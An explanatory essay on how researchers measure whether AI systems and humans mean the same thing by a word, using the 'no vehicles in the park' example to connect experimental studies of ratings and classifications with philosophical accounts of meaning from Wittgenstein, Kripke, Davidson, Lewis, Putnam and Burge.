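# How to measure shared meaning between AI systems and humans

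## What is measured, and the two ways to measure it

Shared meaning between AI systems and humans is the degree to which a person and an AI system mean the same thing by the same word. Researchers in psychology, philosophy, law and machine learning measure it in two main ways. They can ask both parties to define the word or rate it on a scale, then compare the answers. Or they can observe which cases each party treats as falling under the word. The two methods can give opposite results for the same pair of speakers.

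Suppose a town puts up a sign at its park gate that reads "No vehicles". A resident and a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce and answer text) both define "vehicle" as "a means of carrying or transporting something". Despite sharing this definition, they apply the ban differently when a woman arrives on a mobility scooter, a small electric seat on wheels for people with limited mobility. The resident would let her in, but the model's answer is that the ban covers her.

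The sign is an old example in legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart used it to argue that a general word like "vehicle" has a settled core, which includes cars, surrounded by a penumbra of cases that speakers dispute. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies Hart's distinction to the rules that people write for AI systems, and adds that the problem gets much worse when a rule depends on a word like "justice" or "helpfulness" rather than "vehicle".

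Mobility scooters are hard to classify in real law too. According to the UK government's 2026 consultation paper *Reviewing the law for powered mobility devices*, British law defines the class that includes them as "a vehicle" but exempts their riders from some requirements for motor vehicles, such as a driving licence and insurance. A scooter that weighs more than 150 kg (200 kg with medical equipment) or is wider than 85 cm loses the exemption and may legally be used only on the road. A British lawyer could therefore answer yes to "Is it a vehicle?" and, for an ordinary scooter, no to "Does the law treat it as a motor vehicle?"

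### Word, concept, conception and extension

The scooter example shows the difference between four things that ordinary talk about "meaning" mixes together. The word is the string of letters "vehicle", which the resident and the model share. A concept is what a word expresses, and two parties may or may not share it. One word can express more than one concept, as when a doctor calls dirty water a vehicle of disease and isn't talking about transport. A conception is what one party believes about the things a concept covers, and it may be partial or mistaken. The extension is all the cases the concept applies to, which here includes every car and bus and perhaps every mobility scooter.

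Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, similarly distinguishes a concept from a person's private understanding of it. He cites evidence that people differ both in what they take to define a concept and in which things they count as examples of it.

The disagreement at the gate could have several causes. The resident may use "vehicle" for the legal concept of a motor vehicle, while the model uses the same word for a wider concept. They may instead share the concept, but the model may have a false belief about the device, such as that a mobility scooter is a kind of petrol moped. Correcting that belief may change the verdict. Or they may agree that the scooter is a vehicle and disagree only about whether a park ban should keep out a disabled visitor, in which case the concept of a vehicle is not in dispute.

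Experimental evidence supports taking that last possibility seriously. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of items and asked one of three questions: which was the better example of a vehicle, which was the worse violation of a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", or which was the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced people's judgements of violation. A measurer who asks only whether the ban covers the scooter therefore gets an answer that mixes the word's meaning with the rule's purpose. Also asking "Is this a vehicle?" helps separate the two.

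A shared definition may not settle a word's extension. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) attached a dictionary definition of "vehicle" to an invented word, "ailac", so that participants had only the definition to go on, and asked them which items were ailacs. Other participants were asked which items were vehicles. The two groups gave fairly similar answers on ten items, most of them plain vehicles. Their answers differed more when Tobia added fifteen others, including an electric wheelchair, a canoe, a zip line and a pair of crutches. Among American judges, 32.3% of those given the definition included crutches, compared with 8.3% of those asked about vehicles. Most judges given the definition also included a baby shoulder-carrier, which people do not ordinarily call a vehicle. There were only 96 judges across three conditions, so each percentage rests on roughly thirty people,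 but laypeople and law students showed much the same pattern. People evidently know things about the extension of "vehicle" that the definition leaves out, and two parties who share the definition may fill in those gaps differently.

### Ratings and applications

An elicited rating, or "rating", is a requested answer about a concept, such as a score on a scale, a similarity score or a definition. An application is the treatment of a particular case as falling under a concept or not, by sorting, naming, choosing or acting. Behavioural convergence is agreement between people and a model in how they apply a concept across cases, or the growth of that agreement over repeated exchanges.

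In the park gate example, the resident and the model agree perfectly when asked to define "vehicle". If they are asked to rate how typical a vehicle the scooter is, from 1 to 7, the resident might answer 3 and the model 4, a gap too small to cause concern. But they contradict each other when asked whether the scooter counts as a vehicle.

A single contradiction is weak evidence, so suppose the measurer asks both parties about twenty arrivals and they agree on eighteen, or 90%. If the two disagreements are about the mobility scooter and a powered wheelchair, they are of the same kind and suggest a systematic difference that the percentage doesn't show. The measurer therefore needs the list of disagreements as well as the score.

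A party's definition and its verdicts are records of its concept, not the concept itself. The definition states part of how the party understands the concept, in its own words, and the twenty verdicts are a sample of what the party does and doesn't apply it to. How much weight each record deserves depends on what agreement in meaning consists in, and philosophers disagree about that.

### From talking about a concept to using it

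Some tasks have features of both rating and application. In a triplet task, a participant sees three items and says which is the odd one out, or which of two is closer to the third. The measurer requests the answer, as with a rating, and usually treats it as data about similarity. But the participant answers by judging cases, and the task doesn't have to mention the word "vehicle". Suppose the items are a mobility scooter, a wheelchair and a moped. If a resident picks the moped as the odd one out and a model picks the wheelchair, the resident has grouped the scooter with walking aids and the model has grouped it with motor traffic. A measurer would have had some warning of the dispute at the gate from those two choices, but none from the definitions.

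It is more useful to place tasks on a scale that runs from talking about a concept to using it. For the scooter, the common ones fall roughly in this order:

| Task | What the participant faces | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "What is a vehicle?" | A statement about the concept, with no case in view |
| Feature listing, free association | "What are vehicles like?" "What comes to mind?" | Properties or associated words |
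| Score on a scale | "How typical a vehicle is a mobility scooter, from 1 to 7?" | A number attached to a case |
| Triplet task, paired choice | "Scooter, wheelchair, moped: which is the odd one out?" | A choice among cases |
| Sorting | "Is a mobility scooter a vehicle?" | A yes or a no |
| Producing or editing | "Change this device so that it is no longer a vehicle." | A new case, right or wrong |
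| Reference game | "Describe the scooter so that your partner can pick it out from several pictures." | The partner's success or failure |
| Acting | The scooter is at the gate | An open gate or a closed one |

The order is rough because a task's place in it depends on the task's wording. Tobia had 82 people rate ten items from 1 to 7 on whether each was "technically" a vehicle and on whether it was a "prototypical" one. He compared the average scores with the share of other people who had sorted each item as a vehicle. The "technically" scores correlated with sorting at 0.99, where 1 means that two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and the "prototypical" scores at 0.72. So ratings of membership can substitute for sorting almost perfectly, and ratings of typicality less well. These correlations use group averages for ten items, and they do not establish that one person's score predicts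 how that same person would sort the item.

For language models, the two ends of the scale can be much further apart. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly. The potemkin rate, which is how often a model misapplies such a concept, was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them.

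In those figures, the researchers doubled the error rate on the yes-or-no task so that guessing would score 1. Without the doubling, the models got about 28 in 100 classifications wrong and failed about 40 in 100 tasks that required producing or editing, so on this evidence failures were more common towards the "use" end. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The test design, a definition followed by several kinds of use, is less dated.

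### Why the question matters for AI

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that this requires shared concepts, because people state their values in concepts and a system that does not share the concepts cannot share the values. A rule against endangering pedestrians protects only those whom the system classes as pedestrians. Their example is a self-driving Uber that killed a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk; on their account, the system had no concept of anyone crossing there. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, formalized the argument for programs that infer what people want from what they do. Alice prefers the bakery, but the only way there is through a building she does not know is unlocked, so she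 buys her coffee at a fast-food place. A program that assumes she sees every route infers that she prefers fast food. In simulated mazes like this one, the inferences of a program that inferred both Alice's picture of the map and her preferences correlated at 0.970 with the judgements of 100 human participants, against 0.757 for a program that inferred only preferences, though each correlation rests on just four scenarios. In the terms used above, Alice has the concept of an unlocked building but a mistaken conception of this one, so the argument covers mistaken conceptions as well as missing concepts. It supports requiring enough overlap on the cases that a value has to decide, but not a complete match, because people whose concepts overlap imperfectly often agree on values and rules.

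### What a measurer has to settle, in order

Before choosing a test, anyone measuring shared meaning has to specify which kind of agreement they mean. "They describe vehicles alike", "they agree on nine out of ten arrivals" and "they share the concept of a vehicle" are different claims, and evidence for one may not establish the others. A town that wants a reliable gatekeeper needs agreement on how to apply the word "vehicle" to the traffic at its own gate and can ignore definitions, while a school that wants a model to explain words to children has to consider definitions.

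People don't always agree among themselves about what a word covers. Tobia found that laypeople, law students and judges all split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle, so there is no shared human answer for a model to match. Rane and colleagues propose that the degree of sharing between humans should be the minimum for AI systems. Human agreement also determines the noise ceiling, the highest agreement with human data we could expect from a model, given how far people agree with one another and with themselves. If two residents typically agree on 85% of arrivals, a model that agrees with a resident on 85% is doing as well as another resident would.

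It makes sense to pick a task only at this point, and to pick one as close as possible on the scale to the claim. The hard part is deciding how much context to include. Lee and Mouritsen, who favour studying meaning through large collections of real text, object that Tobia's survey leaves out the syntactic and pragmatic context in which people meet a word. The objection has some force, because Tanswell and colleagues found that a rule's purpose affected judgements about the rule, but a measurer interested only in the word has reason to leave the rule out to avoid that influence. Sytsma argues that questionnaires and records of usage give very similar results for "vehicle", and recommends using several kinds of evidence for difficult questions of this sort.

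Two parties can pass the test without sharing the meaning, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this problem is worse with models. Short exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions will expose the mistake. A model that misunderstands in ways no human does can pass the same exam. Tests of application have this weakness too. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to snow in the background. It will agree with people as long as the wolves in the photographs stand in snow. Likewise, a model that turns away anything with a motor would match the resident on cars, vans, motorcycles and prams, so a test of only those cases would never reveal how the model and the resident differ.

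## Philosophical accounts of agreement in meaning

Most people would hesitate to say that the resident means the same by "vehicle" as a model that turns away anything with a motor, however many verdicts the two share. Philosophers of language have long asked what else they would have to share. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) answered that communication requires people to agree not only in their definitions but also in their judgments (§242), meaning their verdicts on cases, such as "that is a vehicle".

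### Agreement in judgments

Wittgenstein compares agreement in meaning to measuring. Describing a method of measurement is different from obtaining results with it, but nobody would call a procedure "measuring" unless its results were fairly constant. Suppose two carpenters give the same explanation of what a metre is and how to use a tape. One finds the same table two metres long every time, while the other finds it one metre long, then three, then two. Their shared explanation would not show that they both measure in metres. Likewise, if two speakers define "vehicle" the same way but their judgments about whether cars and buses are vehicles are inconsistent, they share only the wording of the definition.

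In the preceding remark (§241), an imagined critic asks whether human agreement decides what is true and what is false. Wittgenstein rejects this suggestion. He answers that it is what people say that is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use, which is agreement in "form of life" and not in opinions. A form of life is the shared background of activities and reactions that makes talk intelligible. Two residents can therefore disagree about whether mobility scooters are dangerous, or about a hard case like the scooter at the gate, and still speak the same language. Their disagreement depends on a much larger body of verdicts that they share without discussion. Wittgenstein does not say how large that body has to be.

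Wittgenstein writes in *Philosophical Investigations* that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language (§43). Researchers who prefer to observe what people do with a word can appeal to that remark. But explaining a word is also a way of using it. Parents tell children what words mean, judges define words in their rulings, and listeners ask "What do you mean by 'vehicle'?" Wittgenstein advised anyone who wants to understand talk of meaning to look at what people call explanations of meaning (§560), and he suggested that a person's concept of a game is expressed in the explanations that the person could give, many of them by example (§75). A definition given on request is therefore a sample of use, though a narrow one. Typicality ratings from 1 to 7 are further from ordinary practice, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory rates how typical a scooter is as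 a vehicle. Researchers therefore need to check these ratings against other uses of the word, as in Tobia's comparison of ratings with sorting.

People can also use language well without being able to explain it. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) points out that his five-year-old is a highly competent speaker who cannot explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. His example is about grammar, but the point also applies to meaning. A child who never confuses a lorry with a shed may be unable to define "vehicle", but this is weak evidence that the child doesn't understand the word. Mancoridis and colleagues found the opposite in language models, which defined concepts well but used them unreliably.

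### Kripke's argument from "quus"

Anyone measuring agreement in judgments can check only a finite number of cases. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a much-discussed argument on this limit in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He drew the argument from Wittgenstein's remark that any course of action can be made out to accord with a rule (§201), but presented it as the argument that had struck him, not as a faithful reading.

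Suppose that Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone now asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic objects that, if Jones wants to use "plus" as he always has, he should answer 5. In the past, the sceptic suggests, Jones used "plus" for a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum that Jones has ever done fits both "plus" and "quus". For example, 12 plus 10 and 12 quus 10 are both 22. The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but doubts whether Jones used "plus" to mean addition.

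Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. The sceptic lets Jones look for that fact with a perfect memory, no slips in calculation and knowledge of everything that ever passed through his mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* therefore describes the problem as one about what made it true that Jones meant what he did, rather than how he could know it. An adequate answer has to single out addition from quus and similar functions, and show why Jones ought to answer 125.

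Jones may reply that he learned a rule, not a list of sums. To add x and y, he counts out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, combines them and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what Jones meant by "count". Perhaps he meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps held 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. Any rule Jones cites to explain "count" will consist of more words, which the sceptic can also reinterpret. The same problem affects measurement by definitions. Tobia's experiment with the invented word "ailac" showed that one definition left part of an extension open. Kripke's argument implies more generally that no definition can settle an extension by itself, because somebody has to apply the words in it.

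Jones cannot answer the sceptic by pointing out that addition is the simpler function. Kripke argues that simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis about what Jones meant over another, whereas the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. A researcher who assumes that people mean something by their words can still use simplicity to choose between hypotheses, as scientists ordinarily do, and can pick test cases on which the hypotheses differ. A mental image would not answer the sceptic either, since Jones could apply the image in more than one way. Jones might instead insist that meaning addition is a basic state of mind, not made up of anything else. Kripke concedes that this may be irrefutable but calls it "desperate", because the state would have to fit inside a finite mind and yet determine the right answer to infinitely many sums.

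### The reply from dispositions

Many philosophers have looked for the missing fact in what Jones would say. A disposition is a readiness to behave in some way, even if the occasion never arises. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On the dispositional view, Jones means addition because he is disposed to answer questions of the form "x + y" with the sum. He had never come across 68 + 57, but he would have said 125 if asked. Behavioural tests of AI systems rely on a similar idea, since researchers sample a model's answers to learn how it would answer other questions.

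Kripke's first objection is that Jones's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished reading them. If the rival function agrees with addition for every pair of numbers Jones could handle in his lifetime and gives 5 for the rest, then his dispositions fit both functions equally well.

Defenders of the view answer that Jones would give the sum under ideal conditions, with a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke replies that nobody knows what Jones would say with a bigger brain. He might go insane, or start to follow a rule like quus. The defender could specify that this improved Jones carries out the actual Jones's current intentions, but the sceptic's question was what those intentions are.

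The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a further exchange on this point. Simon Blackburn argued that ordinary dispositions already cover situations that could never occur. We can sensibly say that a glass would break on the star Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before anyone could get it there. Jones's dispositions with small numbers might similarly extend to numbers he will never encounter. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that he has the makings of a world champion. Boghossian's argument seems stronger.

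Mistakes cause a different problem. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We would naturally say that he means addition and adds badly. But if he means whatever function his answers fit, he means a strange function and never gets it wrong. The same problem arises when scoring a model against people. If its answers regularly differ from theirs, it may be misapplying a shared concept or correctly applying a different one, and the answers alone do not settle which. Kripke raised a similar problem about machines. A calculator is finite and can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer wanted it to do.

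Kripke thought that almost all his objections to the dispositional account of meaning came down to one, that Jones's dispositions bear only on what he *would* answer, while what he means by "plus" bears on what he *should* answer. Philosophers still dispute how much this proves. Nearly all of them accept that words have correct and incorrect applications, but many deny that meaning something by a word places anyone under an obligation. The first claim is enough to matter for measurement, because a record of behaviour, however long, does not show which uses are correct, and someone has to supply the standard for judging them.

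### Agreement with a community

The sceptic concludes that no fact about Jones made it true that he meant addition. If so, it seems to follow that nobody ever means anything, which Kripke calls "insane and intolerable". His way out, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to ask when people are entitled to say "Jones means addition" and what use it is to them, instead of what would make it true. They are entitled to say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and when his wrong answers are not often bizarre. Saying it is useful because people depend on such agreement. For example, a shopper who hands over a slip marked "five red apples" needs a grocer who counts as she does.

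Kripke's criterion resembles the design of a behavioural test. It has a vague pass mark, gives extra weight to plain cases, and takes account of the kind of error as well as the number. Someone who answers 115 to 68 + 57 has probably forgotten to carry, while someone who answers 5 may be doing something other than addition. By this standard, researchers should separate the errors a model shares with people from those that people do not make.

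The criterion cannot be applied to a person considered alone. A Robinson Crusoe who has lived on his island since birth may feel sure that "green" fits a certain object, but if he is the only judge, there is no difference between being right and seeming right to him. Kripke infers that following a rule makes sense only within a community whose members can correct one another. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker disagreed in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984). They argued that a practice requires repetition over time but not more than one person, so Crusoe could have one.

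Blackburn's more damaging objection is that a community's dispositions are also finite, so everyone on Earth might be using a function that gives 5 instead of the sum once the numbers are too large for anyone to add. And if Crusoe cannot tell what is right from what seems right to him, a community cannot either, because whatever seems right to all its members will count as right. Jones can catch his own slips by comparing his answers with other people's, but the community as a whole has no such check.

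People can agree and still be wrong, even in ordinary cases. Suppose most people in a town call mushrooms plants. A model that does the same will agree closely with them and be wrong, by a standard they would accept if a biologist explained it to them. A model that denies that mushrooms are plants will get a lower score. So a score for agreement with people measures correctness only if there is a correct answer and the people have it. Biology gives a correct answer about mushrooms, but there may be none about the canoe on which Tobia's respondents split about evenly.

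### A difference in belief or a difference in meaning

Donald Davidson showed why a single disagreement is hard to interpret. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines two friends watching a ketch sail by. One says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The speaker may have misjudged the mast's position, in which case he uses "yawl" as his friend does and has a false belief about this boat. Or he may have seen the mast clearly and use "yawl" for what his friend calls a ketch.

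Davidson argued that people accept a sentence because of both what they take it to mean and what they believe about the world. An observer sees only the acceptance. She can work out the speaker's beliefs or the meaning of his words if she already knows the other, but she cannot get both from one remark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that neither the content of thoughts nor the meaning of words comes first in the order of explanation, so the observer has to work out both at once. He recommended that she start by assuming the speaker is mostly right by her own standards, above all about things in plain view, and look for meanings that fit many sentences together. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. It causes a problem when the speaker is a language model, because an interpreter who assumes that the model shares her beliefs will tend to find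 human meanings in its answers.

To narrow down the possible causes of the disagreement at the park gate, the measurer can ask the resident and the model whether the scooter has a motor, how fast it goes and whether it carries a person. If they agree on all of this and still differ over "Is it a vehicle?", a false belief about the scooter is an unlikely cause, and a difference in meaning becomes more probable. It is still not certain, because they may differ in a general belief about vehicles, and as W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), no sharp line divides what people believe about vehicles from what they mean by the word. The problem is easiest to see with words for probability. Two people who differ over whether rain is "likely" may disagree about the word or about the weather.

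### Convention

David Lewis thought that speakers of a shared language have more in common than using words for the same things. A resident and a visitor may both use "vehicle" for the same things without either knowing or caring what the other does. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis considers two people whose telephone call has been cut off. Both want to resume it, but if both dial they get the engaged tone, and if both wait nothing happens. They avoid this problem if they live in a town where the original caller always rings back. According to Lewis, such a regularity is a convention when the members of a population conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do, and when all of this is common knowledge among them. A different regularity would have worked as well, such as the person who received the call always ringing back.

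Lewis applied this account to words. He proposed that a population speaks a certain language when its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it, meaning that speakers try to say only what is true in that language and hearers assume that they are doing so. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) illustrates the role of expectation with the word "boot", which can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada. A speaker in Toronto who says that there is something in the boot, and means the car, has good reason to expect her listeners to misunderstand her.

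On Lewis's account, matching verdicts are not enough for a shared convention, because two parties may match by accident or out of separate habits. Someone who follows a convention has a reason to switch when other people do, unlike someone with a private habit. To test for this, a measurer could tell both parties that everyone in a town has begun to count mobility scooters as vehicles, then ask them to talk to the townspeople. Experiments like this can show whether a language model's usage changes with what it learns about its listeners, though it is open to dispute whether the model expects anything in Lewis's sense.

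### Matching conceptions

A different tradition holds that two parties share the meaning of "vehicle" when their conceptions of vehicles match, and that their similar verdicts result from this match. This explains some things that an appeal to common behaviour leaves unclear. People who have never discussed electric unicycles apply "vehicle" to them in much the same way, presumably because they have similar ideas of what a vehicle is. A one-sentence explanation can also clear up a misunderstanding before anyone has sorted any cases. Ratings and definitions are central on this view, since the obvious way to find out what people think vehicles are like is to ask them.

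No two people's conceptions match exactly. One resident believes that all vehicles need insurance, another has spent twenty years repairing trams, and a third thinks of horses. If everything people believe about vehicles is part of what they mean by "vehicle", then no two of them have ever meant the same thing by it, and anyone who learns a new fact about buses changes what they mean by the word. Counting only the essential beliefs may not solve this, because people also differ over which features define a concept, as Durstewitz notes, and Quine's argument gives reason to doubt that there is a principled way to pick those features out.

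Most defenders require only that meanings be similar. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, attribute this idea to the logician Gottlob Frege, who thought it unlikely that two speakers attach exactly the same sense to a proper name but held that similar senses are enough for them to communicate. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning. To say that two people's conceptions of a scooter are 80% alike, one has to count the beliefs they share, and sharing a belief already requires a common meaning. The objection also applies to rating scales. A measurer who compares two parties' scores for size, speed and danger assumes that both understand those words in the same way.

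Comparing the distances between items avoids part of this difficulty. If both parties place the mobility scooter nearer to the wheelchair than to the moped, it does not matter which features each used. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed such a comparison for neural networks in 2000, partly in answer to Fodor and Lepore. Representational similarity analysis, which correlates two parties' tables of distances between the same items, uses the same idea. It shows whether two conceptions have a similar layout, but not where each party sets a concept's boundary. A resident and a model could arrange wheelchairs, scooters, mopeds and cars in the same order and at the same distances, while one starts to say "vehicle" at the scooter and the other at the moped.

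### Sharing a concept by deferring to others

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew that both were large deciduous trees but, apart from their names, knew nothing that distinguished them. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Putnam explained this as a division of linguistic labour, in which a few speakers can identify elms and the rest rely on them.

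This is a serious problem for the view that shared meaning is a match between conceptions. If a researcher had asked Putnam to rate elms and beeches for height, leafiness and typicality as trees, he would have given both the same scores. By those scores, his "elm" would have matched his "beech" better than it matched a botanist's "elm". A sorting test would have done no better, because he would have had to guess which tree was which.

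Tyler Burge extended the point to people who hold plainly false beliefs about a concept. *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a patient who knows a good deal about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it affects his wrists and fingers, and that some kinds are worse than others. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it cannot occur there. The patient gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. Burge holds that the patient's original belief was a false belief about arthritis, so he already had the concept, even though he had misapplied the word and would have defined it badly.

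Burge supports this by imagining the same man, with the same bodily history and sensations, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that can affect the thigh. There his complaint would be true, and it would not be about arthritis. Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so what he means must depend partly on the people around him. Burge rejected the objection that the patient was mistaken only about the word and believed he had whatever ailment doctors call "arthritis". He thought this misdescribed what such patients think, since they worry about the disease and not about vocabulary.

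If Putnam and Burge are right, both methods of measurement can mislead in either direction. A speaker can give a wrong definition or verdict and still have the concept. Identical ratings can hide a difference in meaning, as Putnam's own ratings for "elm" and "beech" would. In Burge's story, the patient accepts the doctor's correction. If he had replied that this was simply how he used the word, there would have been a better case for two meanings. A measurer can therefore learn something by correcting a party and recording its response. She should offer false corrections as well as true ones, because a model that accepts both is deferring to whoever is talking to it rather than to the people who know.

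Deference to experts is a limited basis for shared meaning. It requires experts, and "vehicle" has none, although lawyers can say what the law counts as a vehicle. Most users of an AI system also need it to apply concepts correctly, which deference does not ensure. Putnam shared the concept of an elm with foresters, but he could not tell an elm from a beech, so they could not have relied on him to mark elms for felling.

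### Whether a language model takes part in the practice

A language model learns its words from people who know how to use them, so it might share their meanings the way Putnam shared "elm" with botanists. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots* that it does. A random letter generator that happened to produce "Kripke was a philosopher" would not have said anything about Kripke. Koch thinks a language model can refer to him, because its training passes on the reference that names already had in the texts. He extends the claim from proper names to a wider class of general terms. He assumes for the sake of argument that the model has no mind, so his claim does not depend on its having one.

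Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen support a similar conclusion with an example. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads, on an unreliable web page, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her statement is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but it is still about Peano, even though her only belief about him is mistaken. If a model picks up words from text in this way, then its false statements and odd ratings are no evidence that its words refer to something else. High agreement would not be evidence for shared reference either, because the case for shared reference depends on where the words came from. Tests would measure the model's conception of the things that it and its users both refer to.

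Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept much of this account of names but deny that models meet its conditions. Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention, and does not refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions fix meaning in everyday speech too. For example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners had an obvious interpretation on which the sentence was true, but most people would judge that what she said is false, because she meant the animal.

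Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a language model has no intentions of the right kind. They note that software breaks the model's input into short strings and gives each string a number, which is the same for both kinds of bat. But later stages of the network adjust the representation of each string to fit the surrounding text, so the model does represent the two kinds of bat differently. Their more general argument doesn't depend on this point. The same type of network can learn to continue sequences of amino acids or recordings of brain activity, and in every case it is trained to predict the next item. They conclude that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next item and not to talk about bats. On their view, people and models have no shared meaning to measure, and a high score would show only that people can safely read the model's output as if a person had written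 it. That is still worth knowing, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs.

Cappelen and Dever also raise the possibility that a system's outputs have a meaning other than the one an English speaker would give them. If a credit-scoring program prints "Lucie is high risk", the English wording does not guarantee that the output means that Lucie is high risk. They imagine a program that searches medical records, weather data and traffic data for the cause of falling lifespans in a community. It picks out a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent weather system. People may have no word or combination of words for that factor. Davidson's method might not help, because it works by ascribing beliefs and desires, and the program may have none. Cappelen and Dever argue only that such "alien"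 contents are possible, not that present systems have them.

If a system did have such contents, tests would need to include cases where its categories might differ from human ones, and the result need not be a simple yes or no. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could look for contents of their own that resemble or overlap with the system's, or add a new word to their language for whatever the system is sorting by. A measurer who adds such a word would defer to the system, whereas human answers are usually the standard.

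Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no test could show that a model takes part in a linguistic practice. In exchanges between people and models, Fenoglio says, only the people enforce standards of correctness, only they are accountable for what follows, and an output has no standing until a person takes it up. On this view, taking part in a practice means holding a position in which others can challenge one's claims, demand reasons and impose sanctions. Because that position doesn't depend on ability, more capable models come no closer to it, and neither their verdicts nor their accurate reports about themselves count as evidence that they hold it. People could use agreement scores to judge how far to rely on a model's outputs, but not to determine whether the model is a fellow speaker.

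This is persuasive as a claim about responsibility, because the people who act on a model's answer bear the consequences. As a claim about meaning, it relies on Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines correct use. That argument applies equally to an isolated human being and, if Blackburn is right, to a whole community, so it cannot by itself distinguish people from machines. The distinction depends on the further claim that people hold one another to account but do not hold models to account. That is a fact about institutions, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in this practice.

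Lupyan is impatient with tests of membership. He thinks language models have learned to use language, and "What counts is use!" He imagines how people would react if bears discovered fire. Some would insist that it wasn't real fire, while others would wonder whether they had misjudged bears, or fire. Lupyan's argument is strongest against critics who demand explicit knowledge of grammar from a model but not from a child. It is weaker against Fenoglio, who accepts that the models perform fluently but asks about something else.

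A follower of Wittgenstein can set aside the question of participation and ask only whether people and machines act on words in compatible ways. An observer can tell that a pocket calculator has gone wrong if it divides when told to add, without deciding whether it understands addition. This approach measures behavioural convergence and does not require an inner state behind it. However, people also respond to the same words differently. If a friend tells someone to leave the room and not leave it, he might gather from the friend's tone that he should stay in his chair and stop listening, while a stranger given the same instruction might be baffled. People keep their use of words aligned through common training, membership of the same groups and a shared culture, and their usage diverges where these differ. A model's score will therefore depend on which people the measurer asks.

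## How far people share meanings with one another

A model's score depends on which people the measurer asks, so she first has to find out how well those people agree. Suppose half the residents of the town rate the mobility scooter 7 out of 7 as an example of a vehicle, because it has a motor, and the other half rate it 1, because it replaces walking. If the measurer treats the average, 4, as the human meaning, a model that answers 4 would match it exactly even though no resident gave that answer.

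### How many ways people understand one word

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimated how many groups like these exist for ordinary words. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each person one target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician such as Abraham Lincoln. Participants saw 36 pairs drawn from the other nine animals or politicians and chose the member of each pair that was more similar to the target, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each pair came up twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time.

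The researchers grouped people by their answers without fixing the number of groups in advance. They used a statistical model called a "Chinese restaurant process", which assumes that a new person is more likely to join a larger group. If nine people already form groups of six and three, the tenth joins the larger group with probability 6/10, joins the smaller with probability 3/10, and starts a new group with probability 1/10. The model balances this tendency toward few groups against how well the groups explain the answers. The researchers assumed that two members of a group would give the same answer 88% of the time, which is how often people gave the same answer when asked the same question twice. As a result, two people tend to stay in the same group if their answers differ only as much as one person's do between two tries.

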